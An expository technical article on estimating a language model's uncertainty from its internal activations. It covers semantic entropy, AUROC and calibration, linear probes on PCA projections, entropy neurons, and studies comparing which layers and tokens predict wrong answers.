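# Estimating a language model's uncertainty from low-dimensional projections of its activations

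## Activations, uncertainty and projection

Large language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Uncertainty estimation tries to give each answer a score that rises with the chance that the answer is wrong, so that a person or a program can check the doubtful ones. Some methods compute this score from the text of several answers, and others use the probabilities the model assigns to its words. A third group uses activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes as it produces each word. In the open models that researchers mostly study, an activation has about 2,000 to 5,000 entries. One family of methods projects the activation onto a few directions and computes the score from the resulting coordinates.

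### From a question to a probability

Take the question "What is a third divided by a half?", to which the right answer is two-thirds. A language model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a vector of d numbers in a table, the embedding matrix. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

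h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value for one token after one layer is an activation, or hidden state. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that Gaperon, a model built on the Llama design, has 32 layers and d = 4,096, which are typical sizes. For a 12-token question and an 8-token answer, such a model computes 33 vectors for each of the 20 tokens, one from the embedding table and one after every layer, or about 2.7 million numbers in total.

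Only one of these vectors leads directly to the next word: the one at the last token, after the last layer. Attention reaches backwards and never forwards, so the last position is the only one that can draw on the whole question. The model rescales this final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds d numbers for every item in the vocabulary. The product is one score per item, the logit. As *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) spells out, the logit of a single token is the product of the final vector with that token's own column of the matrix. The softmax function then turns logits z into probabilities p:

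p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum over all vocabulary items u

Suppose the vocabulary had only three items, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing by the total of 11.11 gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities. The softmax removes any constant added to all the logits, as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of uncertainty methods. The model picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

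### What there is to estimate

A user wants to know the chance that this answer, the one on the screen, is wrong. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, give the task a formal statement. Let x be the question, y the model's answer and s(y, y\*) a grade between 0 and 1 that compares y with the true answer y\*. The task is to learn a function g with

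g(x, y) ≈ E[ s(y, y\*) | x, y ]

that needs no access to y\*. A high g means confidence, and 1 − g can serve as the uncertainty score. The function takes the answer as an input as well as the question. If a model names Paris as the capital of France on two occasions and London on a third, the question is the same each time, but London should get the higher uncertainty score.

The spread of answers a model might give is a different quantity. It depends on the question and the model, so it is the same whether the model answers Paris or London. Ambiguity is a property of the question alone. "Who won the World Cup?" doesn't specify the sport or the year, so even a model trained on every result could give many defensible answers. Lack of knowledge is the part of the uncertainty that more training data would remove.

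Much of the literature uses the terms aleatoric uncertainty, for randomness that a given model cannot resolve, and epistemic uncertainty, for missing information. If one has a probability distribution over the model's parameters θ, the total entropy H (a measure of spread) splits into two terms:

H[y | x] = E[ H[y | x, θ] ] + I[y; θ | x]

The first term is the average entropy within each possible model. The second, a mutual information, measures how much the possible models disagree. Suppose two equally plausible training runs produce different models, one that always answers 6 to the question about the third and the half, and one that always answers two-thirds. Each model alone has zero entropy, but together they have a total entropy of ln 2, about 0.69, all of it epistemic. Sampling only the first model would never reveal this uncertainty. Liang and colleagues point out that the boundary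 between the two terms depends on the setting, and they cite several recent critics of the split's classical form for language models.

The model that always answers 6 is close to a real one. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes this question among its examples from Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. The model treated "a third" as the number 3 and wrongly answered 6. Six of ten further answers sampled at random also reached 6, and an automatic comparison of meanings put all ten in one group, so the measured spread was zero. That zero overstates the agreement a little, because the other four samples broke off before reaching a result, and two of them had begun to write the third as 1/3.

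Repeated errors of this sort are common enough to matter, though the published figures measure different things. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that in some datasets, when all sampled answers to a question agree in meaning, they are wrong nearly half the time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that for about 12% of the hallucinations (fluent but false answers) of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, all ten runs gave identical outputs. Lack of knowledge does not explain every such case. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) studies errors on questions that the same model can otherwise answer correctly, and finds that 10% to 40% of these hallucinations exceed the threshold for high certainty.

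The spread can also be zero when the model makes no claim. When asked which television creatures ate Blue String Pudding, the Llama model in Ji and colleagues' experiments replied all ten times that it had no information. The spread is zero even though the replies make it plain that the model lacks the knowledge.

### Entropy over tokens and entropy over meanings

Token entropy measures the spread of the next-token distribution at position t of an answer:

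H(t) = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), with the sum over the vocabulary

The probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 above have an entropy of 0.83 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A distribution of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.11 nats. A whole answer's score is usually the average entropy over its token positions, so a two-token answer with these entropies would score 0.47. Some authors give important tokens more weight.

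The trouble is that token entropy counts every difference in wording. A model that hesitates between "Paris" and "It's Paris" has a high token entropy and nothing to be unsure about. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy as the remedy. It takes three steps: sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy over the groups. With c for a group of answers,

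p(c | x) = Σ p(y | x), with the sum over the answers y in c

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), with the sum over the groups

In their example, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers gives groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33. When a model's probabilities are unavailable, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, estimate each group's probability from the fraction of answers in it, so a group with nine answers out of ten gets a probability of 0.9.

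A second language model groups two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found their classifier right in 92.7% of cases on one question set and 95.5% on another. The classifier can wrongly merge answers or wrongly separate them. For example, a Llama 2 model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The procedure of Farquhar and colleagues put these answers in separate groups and flagged a harmless difference in precision as a likely error.

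*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that, for a single model, semantic entropy is the aleatoric part of the decomposition above. It also describes the epistemic part as particularly hard to estimate for models with billions of parameters. Farquhar and colleagues accept the resulting limitation and aim to detect only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. They do not claim to detect when a model is consistently wrong.

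### Ranking and calibration

To test an uncertainty score, researchers need a correctness label for each answer and a measure of how well the scores match the labels. The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy without the grouping step, across 30 combinations of model and task.

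Calibration, unlike AUROC, measures how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Suppose a model gives three right answers with confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and three wrong answers with confidences of 0.96, 0.95 and 0.91. Every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. Yet the average confidence is 0.96 and only half the answers are right, a gap of 0.46. If all six answers had a confidence of 0.5 instead, the gap would be zero, but every pair of a right and a wrong answer would be tied and the AUROC would fall to 0.5. Any strictly increasing transformation of a score leaves its AUROC unchanged but can greatly change its calibration.

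Research in this area relies heavily on ranking measures. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 judge their methods by correctness, and 81 of those report only ranking measures. Papers that report a high AUROC therefore often give no evidence on whether answers assigned 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time.

The labels are also imperfect. Liu and colleagues count an answer as right if its word overlap with the reference answer reaches 0.3 on a standard scale, whereas Ji and colleagues ask another language model to judge. When Ji and colleagues checked supposed hallucinations with low semantic entropy, they found that some were labelling errors, caused by a faulty reference answer or a wrong judgement by the model.

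The AUROC also quantifies the problem of repeated wrong answers. If all the sampled answers fall into one group, semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on such questions is 0.5. Ma and colleagues isolated these questions for two models and two datasets and scored the same answers with a measure computed directly from the logits, which reached an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67. This signal is weak, but it comes from before the softmax, on questions where agreement between sampled answers doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

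### Probes and projections

A linear probe is the simplest way to get a score from an activation. It is a small classifier that researchers train on activations and correctness labels while the language model itself stays fixed:

estimated chance of error = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Here w·h is the sum of the d entries of the activation, each multiplied by its own weight, and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b so that the output is high for wrong answers and low for right ones. Farquhar and colleagues used a probe of this type on the final hidden state as a baseline, with 400 training examples per dataset. Its average AUROC was 0.687, about the same as that of plain entropy. A probe on a 4,096-dimensional activation has 4,096 weights, and with about ten times as many weights as examples, it can usually separate the training answers perfectly even if the labels are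 random. Two ways to reduce this overfitting are to penalise large weights, which is called regularisation, and to give the probe fewer inputs.

Projection does the latter. Choose k directions in the d-dimensional space, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and write them as the columns of a matrix V. Then

z = Vᵀh

is a vector of k coordinates, each saying how far h extends along one direction. All the combinations of the k directions form a subspace, and z gives the position of h within it. A linear probe on z, with weights a, computes a·z = (Va)·h. It is thus still a linear probe on the full activation, only with weights confined to the subspace. Projection adds no information. Whether it loses anything that matters depends on the directions, and so the methods differ mainly in how they choose them.

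Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most. For example, a toy model with d = 3 might have the six activations (6, 4, 3), (2, 0, 3), (4, 2, 5), (4, 2, 1), (4.5, 1.5, 3) and (3.5, 2.5, 3). Their mean μ is (4, 2, 3). After subtracting it, the first two become ±(2, 2, 0), the next two ±(0, 0, 2) and the last two ±(0.5, −0.5, 0). The squared lengths of the three pairs sum to 16, 8 and 1. So the first principal direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2, with 64% of the variance, and the second is (0, 0, 1), with 32%. Projecting onto these two directions discards the remaining 4% of the variance.

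To project a new activation, h = (5, 4, 2), PCA first subtracts the mean, which gives h − μ = (1, 2, −1), and then computes z = Vᵀ(h − μ). The first coordinate is (1 + 2)/√2 = 2.12 and the second is −1. The pair (2.12, −1) replaces the three original numbers. Rebuilding the activation from the pair gives (5.5, 3.5, 2), which differs from the original by 0.71, all of it along the discarded direction (1, −1, 0)/√2. PCA chooses directions that maximise variance, without regard to correctness, so it can discard a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. If they differed only along (1, −1, 0)/√2, the two coordinates would not distinguish them.

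PCA uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix X as USVᵀ. The columns of U are directions at right angles to each other, as are the columns of V, and S holds the singular values, which are non-negative and in descending order. If the rows of X are the six activations with the mean removed, the columns of V are the principal directions and the singular values are 4, 2.83 and 1, the square roots of 16, 8 and 1. If the mean is not removed, the first direction tends to point towards the average activation instead of along the differences between activations. The SVD also applies to other matrices. Liang and colleagues, for instance, take their directions from the unembedding matrix.

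Ji and colleagues used PCA with k = 2 on a model's activations at the last token of each question. They plotted the two coordinates for questions that the model answered with heavy hedging and for questions that it answered with little or no hedging. From the middle layers on, the points form two distinct clusters. The plot somewhat overstates how well the method separates answers, because it includes only the most and the least hedged ones. It also concerns the uncertainty that a model expresses in words, which correlates only moderately with the spread of its answers.

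The k coordinates in z are often called a low-dimensional embedding of the activation, which can be confused with an answer embedding. An answer embedding is a vector that a separate text-embedding model assigns to a finished answer. Anyone with the text can compute it, and two identical texts get identical vectors even if the models that wrote them had different activations. Computing an activation requires the model's weights and a pass through its layers. Farquhar and colleagues call their probe on the final hidden state "embedding regression", though its input is an activation.

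Liu and colleagues' method falls between the two because it uses activations, but from a second language model rather than the one that generated the answer. They feed the question and the finished answer to this second model and train a classifier on its activations and token entropies. On trivia questions answered by Llama 2 7B, features from Gemma 7B gave an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.897 for features from Llama 2 itself. Evidently, part of what a classifier finds in activations can come from processing the question and answer as text, without access to the computation that produced the answer.

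## Why activations carry information about confidence

The case for estimating a model's uncertainty from its own activations rests on four premises:

1. The next-token probabilities are a function of the last hidden state, so the state holds at least as much information as they do.
2. Training on next-token prediction rewards probabilities that match frequencies, so a model predicts better if its activations represent how sure it should be.
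3. The state has components that barely affect the logits.
4. Some of what the output does not show correlates with correctness.

Even if all four are true, a probe might predict errors from a question's topic or difficulty rather than from the model's own confidence.

### From the hidden state to the output

The last hidden state is the only activation that enters the final steps, from the rescaling to the softmax. Anyone who has it and the model's weights can therefore compute the next-token probabilities, and from them the token entropy or any similar score. Liang and colleagues place this step in a chain of four things that one can observe in a model:

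component updates → hidden state → token probabilities → distribution over meanings

The component updates are the separate vectors that attention heads and feed-forward networks add to the residual stream. Each step discards information. Summing the updates removes the record of which component contributed what, rescaling the hidden state removes its length, and grouping answers by meaning removes their wording.

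The guarantee covers only one token. When the model computes the later words of an answer, it attends to activations from earlier layers and earlier tokens, which the last hidden state at the end of the question does not determine. A simple probe also may not be able to extract what the state contains. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and one direction in the activation space carries the difference t between their logits. At t = 0, both tokens have a probability of 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69 nats. At t = 3 and t = −3, the entropy is 0.19 nats. The output of a linear probe on t either always rises or always falls as t increases, so the probe must place the uncertain case between the two confident ones. It ranks one of them correctly and the other wrongly, for an AUROC of 0.5. A probe given t² would separate the cases perfectly.

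The logits also preserve much of the information in the hidden state. Liang and colleagues note that researchers often assume the unembedding matrix has full rank, in which case different rescaled states give different logits. Since there are tens of thousands of logits and only a few thousand entries in the state, one could then in principle solve for the rescaled state. When a probe on the hidden state beats a score from the output, such as the entropy or the highest probability, the reason may be that the score is a crude summary of the output.

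### What training rewards

During pretraining, the loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token. Suppose that in some context one word follows 70% of the time and another 30%. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for 0.5 each and 0.76 for 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies. A model that assigns 0.7 to the most likely word in this context and 0.99 in a more predictable one must have different hidden states in the two contexts, so training favours activations that vary with predictability.

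In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested the calibration of Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On questions with lettered answer options, the largest model's probabilities for the letters closely matched how often those options were right. Calibration improved with model size, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" made it considerably worse. Models further trained on human preference ratings looked badly miscalibrated, although dividing their logits by 2.5 largely corrected this on three test sets.

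However, a claim can be common in text and still be false. If eight in ten texts complete a sentence with a popular myth, a model minimizes its loss by giving the myth a probability of 0.8. Kadavath and colleagues concede that their analysis does not distinguish between what is true and what people say.

A language model's activations may hold information about whether its answer is right that its output lacks. Liu and colleagues start from a standard result about classifiers. If a classifier achieves the lowest possible cross-entropy loss on a label, its output contains everything the input can reveal about that label. For example, if an ideal spam filter gives two messages a probability of 0.7, rereading them will not show which is more likely to be spam. This result does not carry over to the correctness of a language model's answers, because the model was trained to predict the next token,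 not whether an answer is right. The proof shows only that activations can hold more information about correctness than the output does, so experiments are needed to find out whether this is true of a particular model.

### Entropy neurons and the effective null space

A neuron here is one entry in the middle layer of a feed-forward network. The network multiplies the neuron's activation by a fixed output vector and adds the result to the residual stream. A typical neuron in the last layer raises some logits and lowers others. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies a few neurons that barely change the logits relative to one another. Their output vectors are unusually long, even though training penalises large weights. Yet their direct effect is to add nearly the same constant to every logit, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change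 the softmax output. Earlier work had named them entropy neurons.

To find out how entropy neurons work, Stolfo and colleagues computed the singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with d = 768. The singular values drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th, so moving a hidden state along the last dozen or so directions hardly changes the logits. Stolfo and colleagues call the space formed by these directions an effective null space, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to it.

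They make the hidden state longer by writing to the part of it that the unembedding doesn't read. The final normalisation then divides the state by a measure of its size, which is the standard deviation of its entries in GPT-2 and their root mean square in Llama models. A longer state means a larger divisor, which shrinks the part that the unembedding does read and therefore the logits.

Suppose this part has length 10 and gives logits of 4, 2 and 0. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it. The new length is √(100 + 300) = 20, so the normalisation divides by twice as much and the logits halve to 2, 1 and 0. The tokens stay in the same order, but their probabilities change from 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy rises from about 0.44 to 0.83 nats.

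Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by fixing one neuron at a time at its average activation and measuring how much the model's loss changed over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated this with the divisor held at its original value, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. In Llama 2 7B, a similar group of neurons writes mainly to the 40 weakest directions of the unembedding, about 1% of all directions. Results for models from the Pythia, Phi and Gemma families were broadly consistent.

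One of these neurons in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. The effect was clear when 100-token passages were each repeated. The model could copy the second half of the input from the first, so its entropy fell, and capping the neuron at its average activation from the first half lowered entropy in the second half by up to a further 70%. The neuron's activation depends on attention heads that detect repetition, since disabling three of them brought it close to its level in the first half.

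The paper also describes token frequency neurons, which directly adjust the logits to move the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text. Models tend to fall back on these frequencies when they are uncertain.

The effective null space is small, and what entropy neurons write there does reach the output, as higher entropy, so it isn't a separate store of confidence hidden from the output. But the output doesn't show where that entropy came from. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 may be unaffected by entropy neurons, or an entropy neuron may have halved them from 4, 2 and 0. A probe on the state before the final normalisation could distinguish these two cases, but no score based on the probabilities could. The experiments measured next-token loss, so they don't show whether this difference helps to predict wrong answers.

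### Signals of correctness in the activations

The early studies showed that classifiers could predict correctness from activations, but not that the activations contained more information about correctness than the output did. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model knows the answer to a question, before it gives one. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the fraction that were correct as the target. They attached an extra output to the activation at the question's last token and trained it together with the whole model. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864. Because the training also changed the language model, the result does not show that a probe could have read the same information from the original activations.

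Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, leaving the model itself fixed. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they fed the statements to OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B and took activations from five of the 32 layers, from the 16th to the last. For each layer they trained a small network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, using five topics for training and a sixth for testing. The statements came from a dataset, so the classifier judged whether a given text was true, not how confident the model was in its own answer. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) later applied the design to models' answers and used the classifier's output as a confidence score. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) includes the same kind of classifier in tests on altered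 versions of statements, and concludes in its subtitle that "truthfulness representations rely on superficial resemblance".

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. They sampled ten answers to each question, computed the semantic entropy, and split the questions into high and low groups at the threshold that made the entropies within each group as similar as possible. They then trained a linear probe to predict a question's group from one activation. The trained probe needs only one answer, or none if it reads the last token of the question. Across four question sets and several models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the probes generally detected high semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 for short answers. Probes that read only the question did slightly worse than those that read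 the end of the answer.

Kossen and colleagues used these probes to predict wrong answers on the question sets the probes were trained on. The probes did about as well as ones trained on correctness labels, but less well than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. This is strong evidence that one activation can predict how widely a model's answers will vary, but that variation is a property of the output. Like semantic entropy, the probes can also miss errors that the model makes consistently, because a question is labeled "low" entropy when all ten answers agree on the same error.

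Liu and colleagues tested directly whether activations add information about confidence beyond what the output provides. They trained a classifier on features of the token probabilities, such as entropies, and then added hidden activations. The test covered three models and four datasets: two for question answering, one for translation, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions. Adding activations raised the AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.013 and 0.140. The gains were largest for Llama 2 7B, whose token probabilities were a poor guide on their own.

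Liang and colleagues made a more systematic comparison in 2026. They started with features of the meanings of 20 sampled answers and added features from the token probabilities, then the hidden states, then the component updates. At each stage they trained a probe to predict whether the answer was right. The AUROC values were as follows:

| Question set and model | Meanings | + token probabilities | + hidden states | + component updates |
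|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B Base | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B Base | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.921 |
| PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
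| MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B Base | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

For the instruction-tuned Qwen model, adding hidden states raises AUROC by 0.024 on TriviaQA and 0.036 on PopQA, both sets of open-ended factual questions. For the other two models, the gain is less than 0.01. On MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, hidden states add almost nothing. In three cases, adding features slightly lowers AUROC. More features cannot contain less information, so these drops must come from the difficulty of fitting a probe to more inputs.

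Even when hidden states improve uncertainty estimates only slightly on average, they can help more on particular questions. With the instruction-tuned Qwen model, they helped most on errors that the model made with high confidence. Liang and colleagues give an example in which Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct, a very small model, answers a mathematics question. Its sampled answers agree on a wrong result, so the spread over meanings is low, but the hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This single example does not show how often the activations would reveal such errors.

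In the same study, the researchers tested whether the signal comes from the unembedding matrix's effective null space, the directions that barely affect the logits. They split the hidden state into its projection onto the matrix's strongest directions and the remainder. A probe on the remainder alone reached a high AUROC, but a probe on the full state was barely better than one on the strong directions. The weak directions therefore carry information about correctness, but nearly all of it is also present in the part of the state that shapes the logits. This is evidence against the idea that the effective null space explains why activations predict correctness better than output scores do.

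### Topic, difficulty or the model's own confidence

A probe can do quite well by recognising the topic of a question. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 history questions correctly and 40 of 100 medical ones. An uncertainty score that is high for every medical question and low for every history question has an AUROC of 0.71 over the whole set, but is no better than guessing within either topic.

On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, Kossen and colleagues' probes on Llama 2 7B reached a very high AUROC for semantic entropy even in the early layers. BioASQ is the only one of their four sets with many yes-or-no questions, which usually have low semantic entropy because few different answers are possible, so the probe could do well by detecting the form of the question. They suggest that probes trained on correctness labels may use similar shortcuts, such as detecting a field in which the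 model is often right. On question sets outside the training data, the semantic entropy probes had a higher AUROC than the correctness probes, by an average of 0.02 to 0.11 depending on the model.

Control tasks measure how well a probe can do when the labels are meaningless. The researcher keeps the activations, replaces the correctness labels with one coin flip per question, and trains the same probe again. The probe may memorise the training set, but its AUROC on new questions should be about 0.5. A clearly higher value is a sign of leakage, such as questions that appear in both the training and test sets.

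A more demanding version flips one coin per topic to label every question on that topic, in both training and testing. A probe can then succeed on new questions by detecting the topic and applying the label it learned for it. If the probe scores 0.95 on this control and 0.80 on the real labels, the 0.80 is weak evidence that the activations represent correctness, because the probe is flexible enough to learn an arbitrary rule about topics. A control score near 0.5 would make it much less likely that such a rule explains the 0.80. But random labels cannot rule out that the probe relies on difficulty or style. If long questions are harder, a probe that uses only question length will fail every control task and still predict the real labels.

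A better test for difficulty is to keep the question the same and change the information the model is given. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates of the probability of high entropy, which had been concentrated around 0.9, also fell, though the probe had not been trained with such passages. Kadavath and colleagues observed the same effect with P(IK). For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, their model's P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the one in Idaho.

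The extra text alone does not explain such increases. Kadavath and colleagues also tested school mathematics problems with hints added to the prompt. Good hints raised P(IK) the most, misleading hints still raised it somewhat, and hints taken from other problems lowered it.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also compares two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on the 826 that only B answered correctly. B averaged 0.409 on the first set and 0.477 on the second. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would have higher averages on the same set. Instead, each model's average was higher on the questions that it alone answered correctly, though only by about six percentage points.

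This pattern could also arise if A learned from its training labels which topics it is good at, which any other model could learn too. So the researchers trained each model to predict the other's success. A and B predicted A's right answers equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.863. A model's own activations gave a modest advantage only for B's right answers, where B reached 0.872 and A reached 0.846.

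Liu and colleagues also took features from a second model, with similarly mixed results. Those features beat the answering model's own in five of 12 comparisons, including all four for Llama 2 7B. For Llama 3 8B, the model's own features were better on all four datasets. The widest gap was on MMLU, where they gave an AUROC of 0.830, compared with 0.766 for features from Gemma 7B. The part of the signal that comes from reading the text need not be superficial, since the second model's features may encode the right answer and the fact that the text contradicts it.

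## Choosing which activations to extract

In a model with 32 layers and d = 4,096, the layer outputs for a 200-token answer come to

32 × 4,096 × 200 = 26,214,400 numbers

or about 52 megabytes at two bytes per number. The activations for 10,000 such answers would fill more than half a terabyte. Most methods keep a single vector of 4,096 numbers, from one layer and from either one token or an average over tokens. That choice divides the count by 6,400. If a method then projects the vector onto 512 directions, it divides the count by only another eight. The choice of layer and token is therefore by far the larger reduction, and no projection can recover what it discards.

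### The Grounding Probe study

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) compares several of these choices on the same data. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up passages and a language model writes a response based on them. The task was to detect responses that contain anything the passages don't support. The data come from RAGTruth, a public benchmark in which human annotators marked the unsupported spans in responses by six models from 2023. The responses are answers to questions, summaries, and texts based on structured records. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 responses and tested on 2,700 others, of which 34.9% had at least one unsupported span.

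The probe uses activations from an observer, a model that did not write the response. The observer processes the passages, the question and the finished response in one pass, without generating any text. The probe averages the observer's activations at one middle layer over the response tokens, rescales each entry, projects the result onto 512 principal components and applies a logistic regression. With four observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC on the test set was between 0.879 and 0.894. Part of that AUROC comes from differences in error rate between the three tasks. For the largest observer, the average AUROC within tasks was 0.859, compared with 0.894 over the whole test set.

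To choose the token and layer, Rathmayr and colleagues ran a separate comparison with five-fold cross-validation on 5,000 training responses. Its AUROC values are lower than those on the test set and are comparable only with one another:

| Activations used | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over response, selected middle layer | 0.733 | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.785 |
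| Mean over response, final layer | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.736 | 0.732 |
| Second-last response token, its best layer | 0.632 | 0.655 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
| Last token before the response, its best layer | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.523 |

### Question tokens or answer tokens

Scores from the activation at the last token before the response were barely better than guessing. The observer cannot attend to later tokens, so its activation at this token is the same whatever response follows. RAGTruth pairs each context with responses from six models, so all six get the same score, which cannot separate the unsupported responses from the others. The score also cannot reflect which model wrote the response, which would help because the share of hallucinated responses ranges from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral 7B.

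This does not fully explain a value so close to 0.5. The prompt reveals the task, and the share of hallucinated responses in the test set ranges from 17.8% to 64.3% across the three tasks, so a score based on the task alone would have an AUROC of about 0.73 on that set. Either the 5,000 responses in the comparison had a more even mix, or the probe did not use this information.

The token before the answer can be more useful when the activations come from the model that is about to answer, as with the semantic entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues. At that token, the model has done the computation that determines its first word, and the result may depend on whether the model has learned the relevant fact. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that, across 444 programming tasks, the activation at the last prompt token predicts whether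 a model's first attempt will pass the tests. Prompt length alone predicts success better than chance, so the study removes the part of each entry of the activation that varies linearly with length.

A probe on the question may still mostly measure how hard the question is for any model. *HARISSA* (2026), a study of self-checks for models on local devices, compares probes applied before and after the model answers. The earlier probe came closest to the later one on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. A separate text classifier given only the BBH question predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.74, so much of the difficulty was predictable from the wording. The same kind of classifier reached only 0.53 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions where success depends more on whether the particular model knows the fact.

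In 2024, Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on the middle-layer activation of the question's last token, the answer's last token, or both, together with features of the token probabilities. Classifiers that used the question alone consistently did worse than a comparison classifier that had features of the answer. Adding the question's activation to the answer's made little difference, as one would expect if attention had already carried the useful information from the question into the answer's last token. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found a benefit from combining the two activations.

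The signal can also get stronger as the model writes. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, trained probes on final-layer activations of four open models to predict whether their programs would pass all tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic problems, the AUROC for Qwen3-Coder was 0.863 at the first token of the response, 0.880 at the first token of code and 0.903 at the last token of code. For all four models, the AUROC was higher at the last code token than at the first response token, by 0.037 to 0.093. The pattern was weaker on BigCodeBench, which requires using software libraries. With the benchmark's shorter prompts, GPT-OSS-20B had an AUROC of 0.64 at both the first response token and the last code token.

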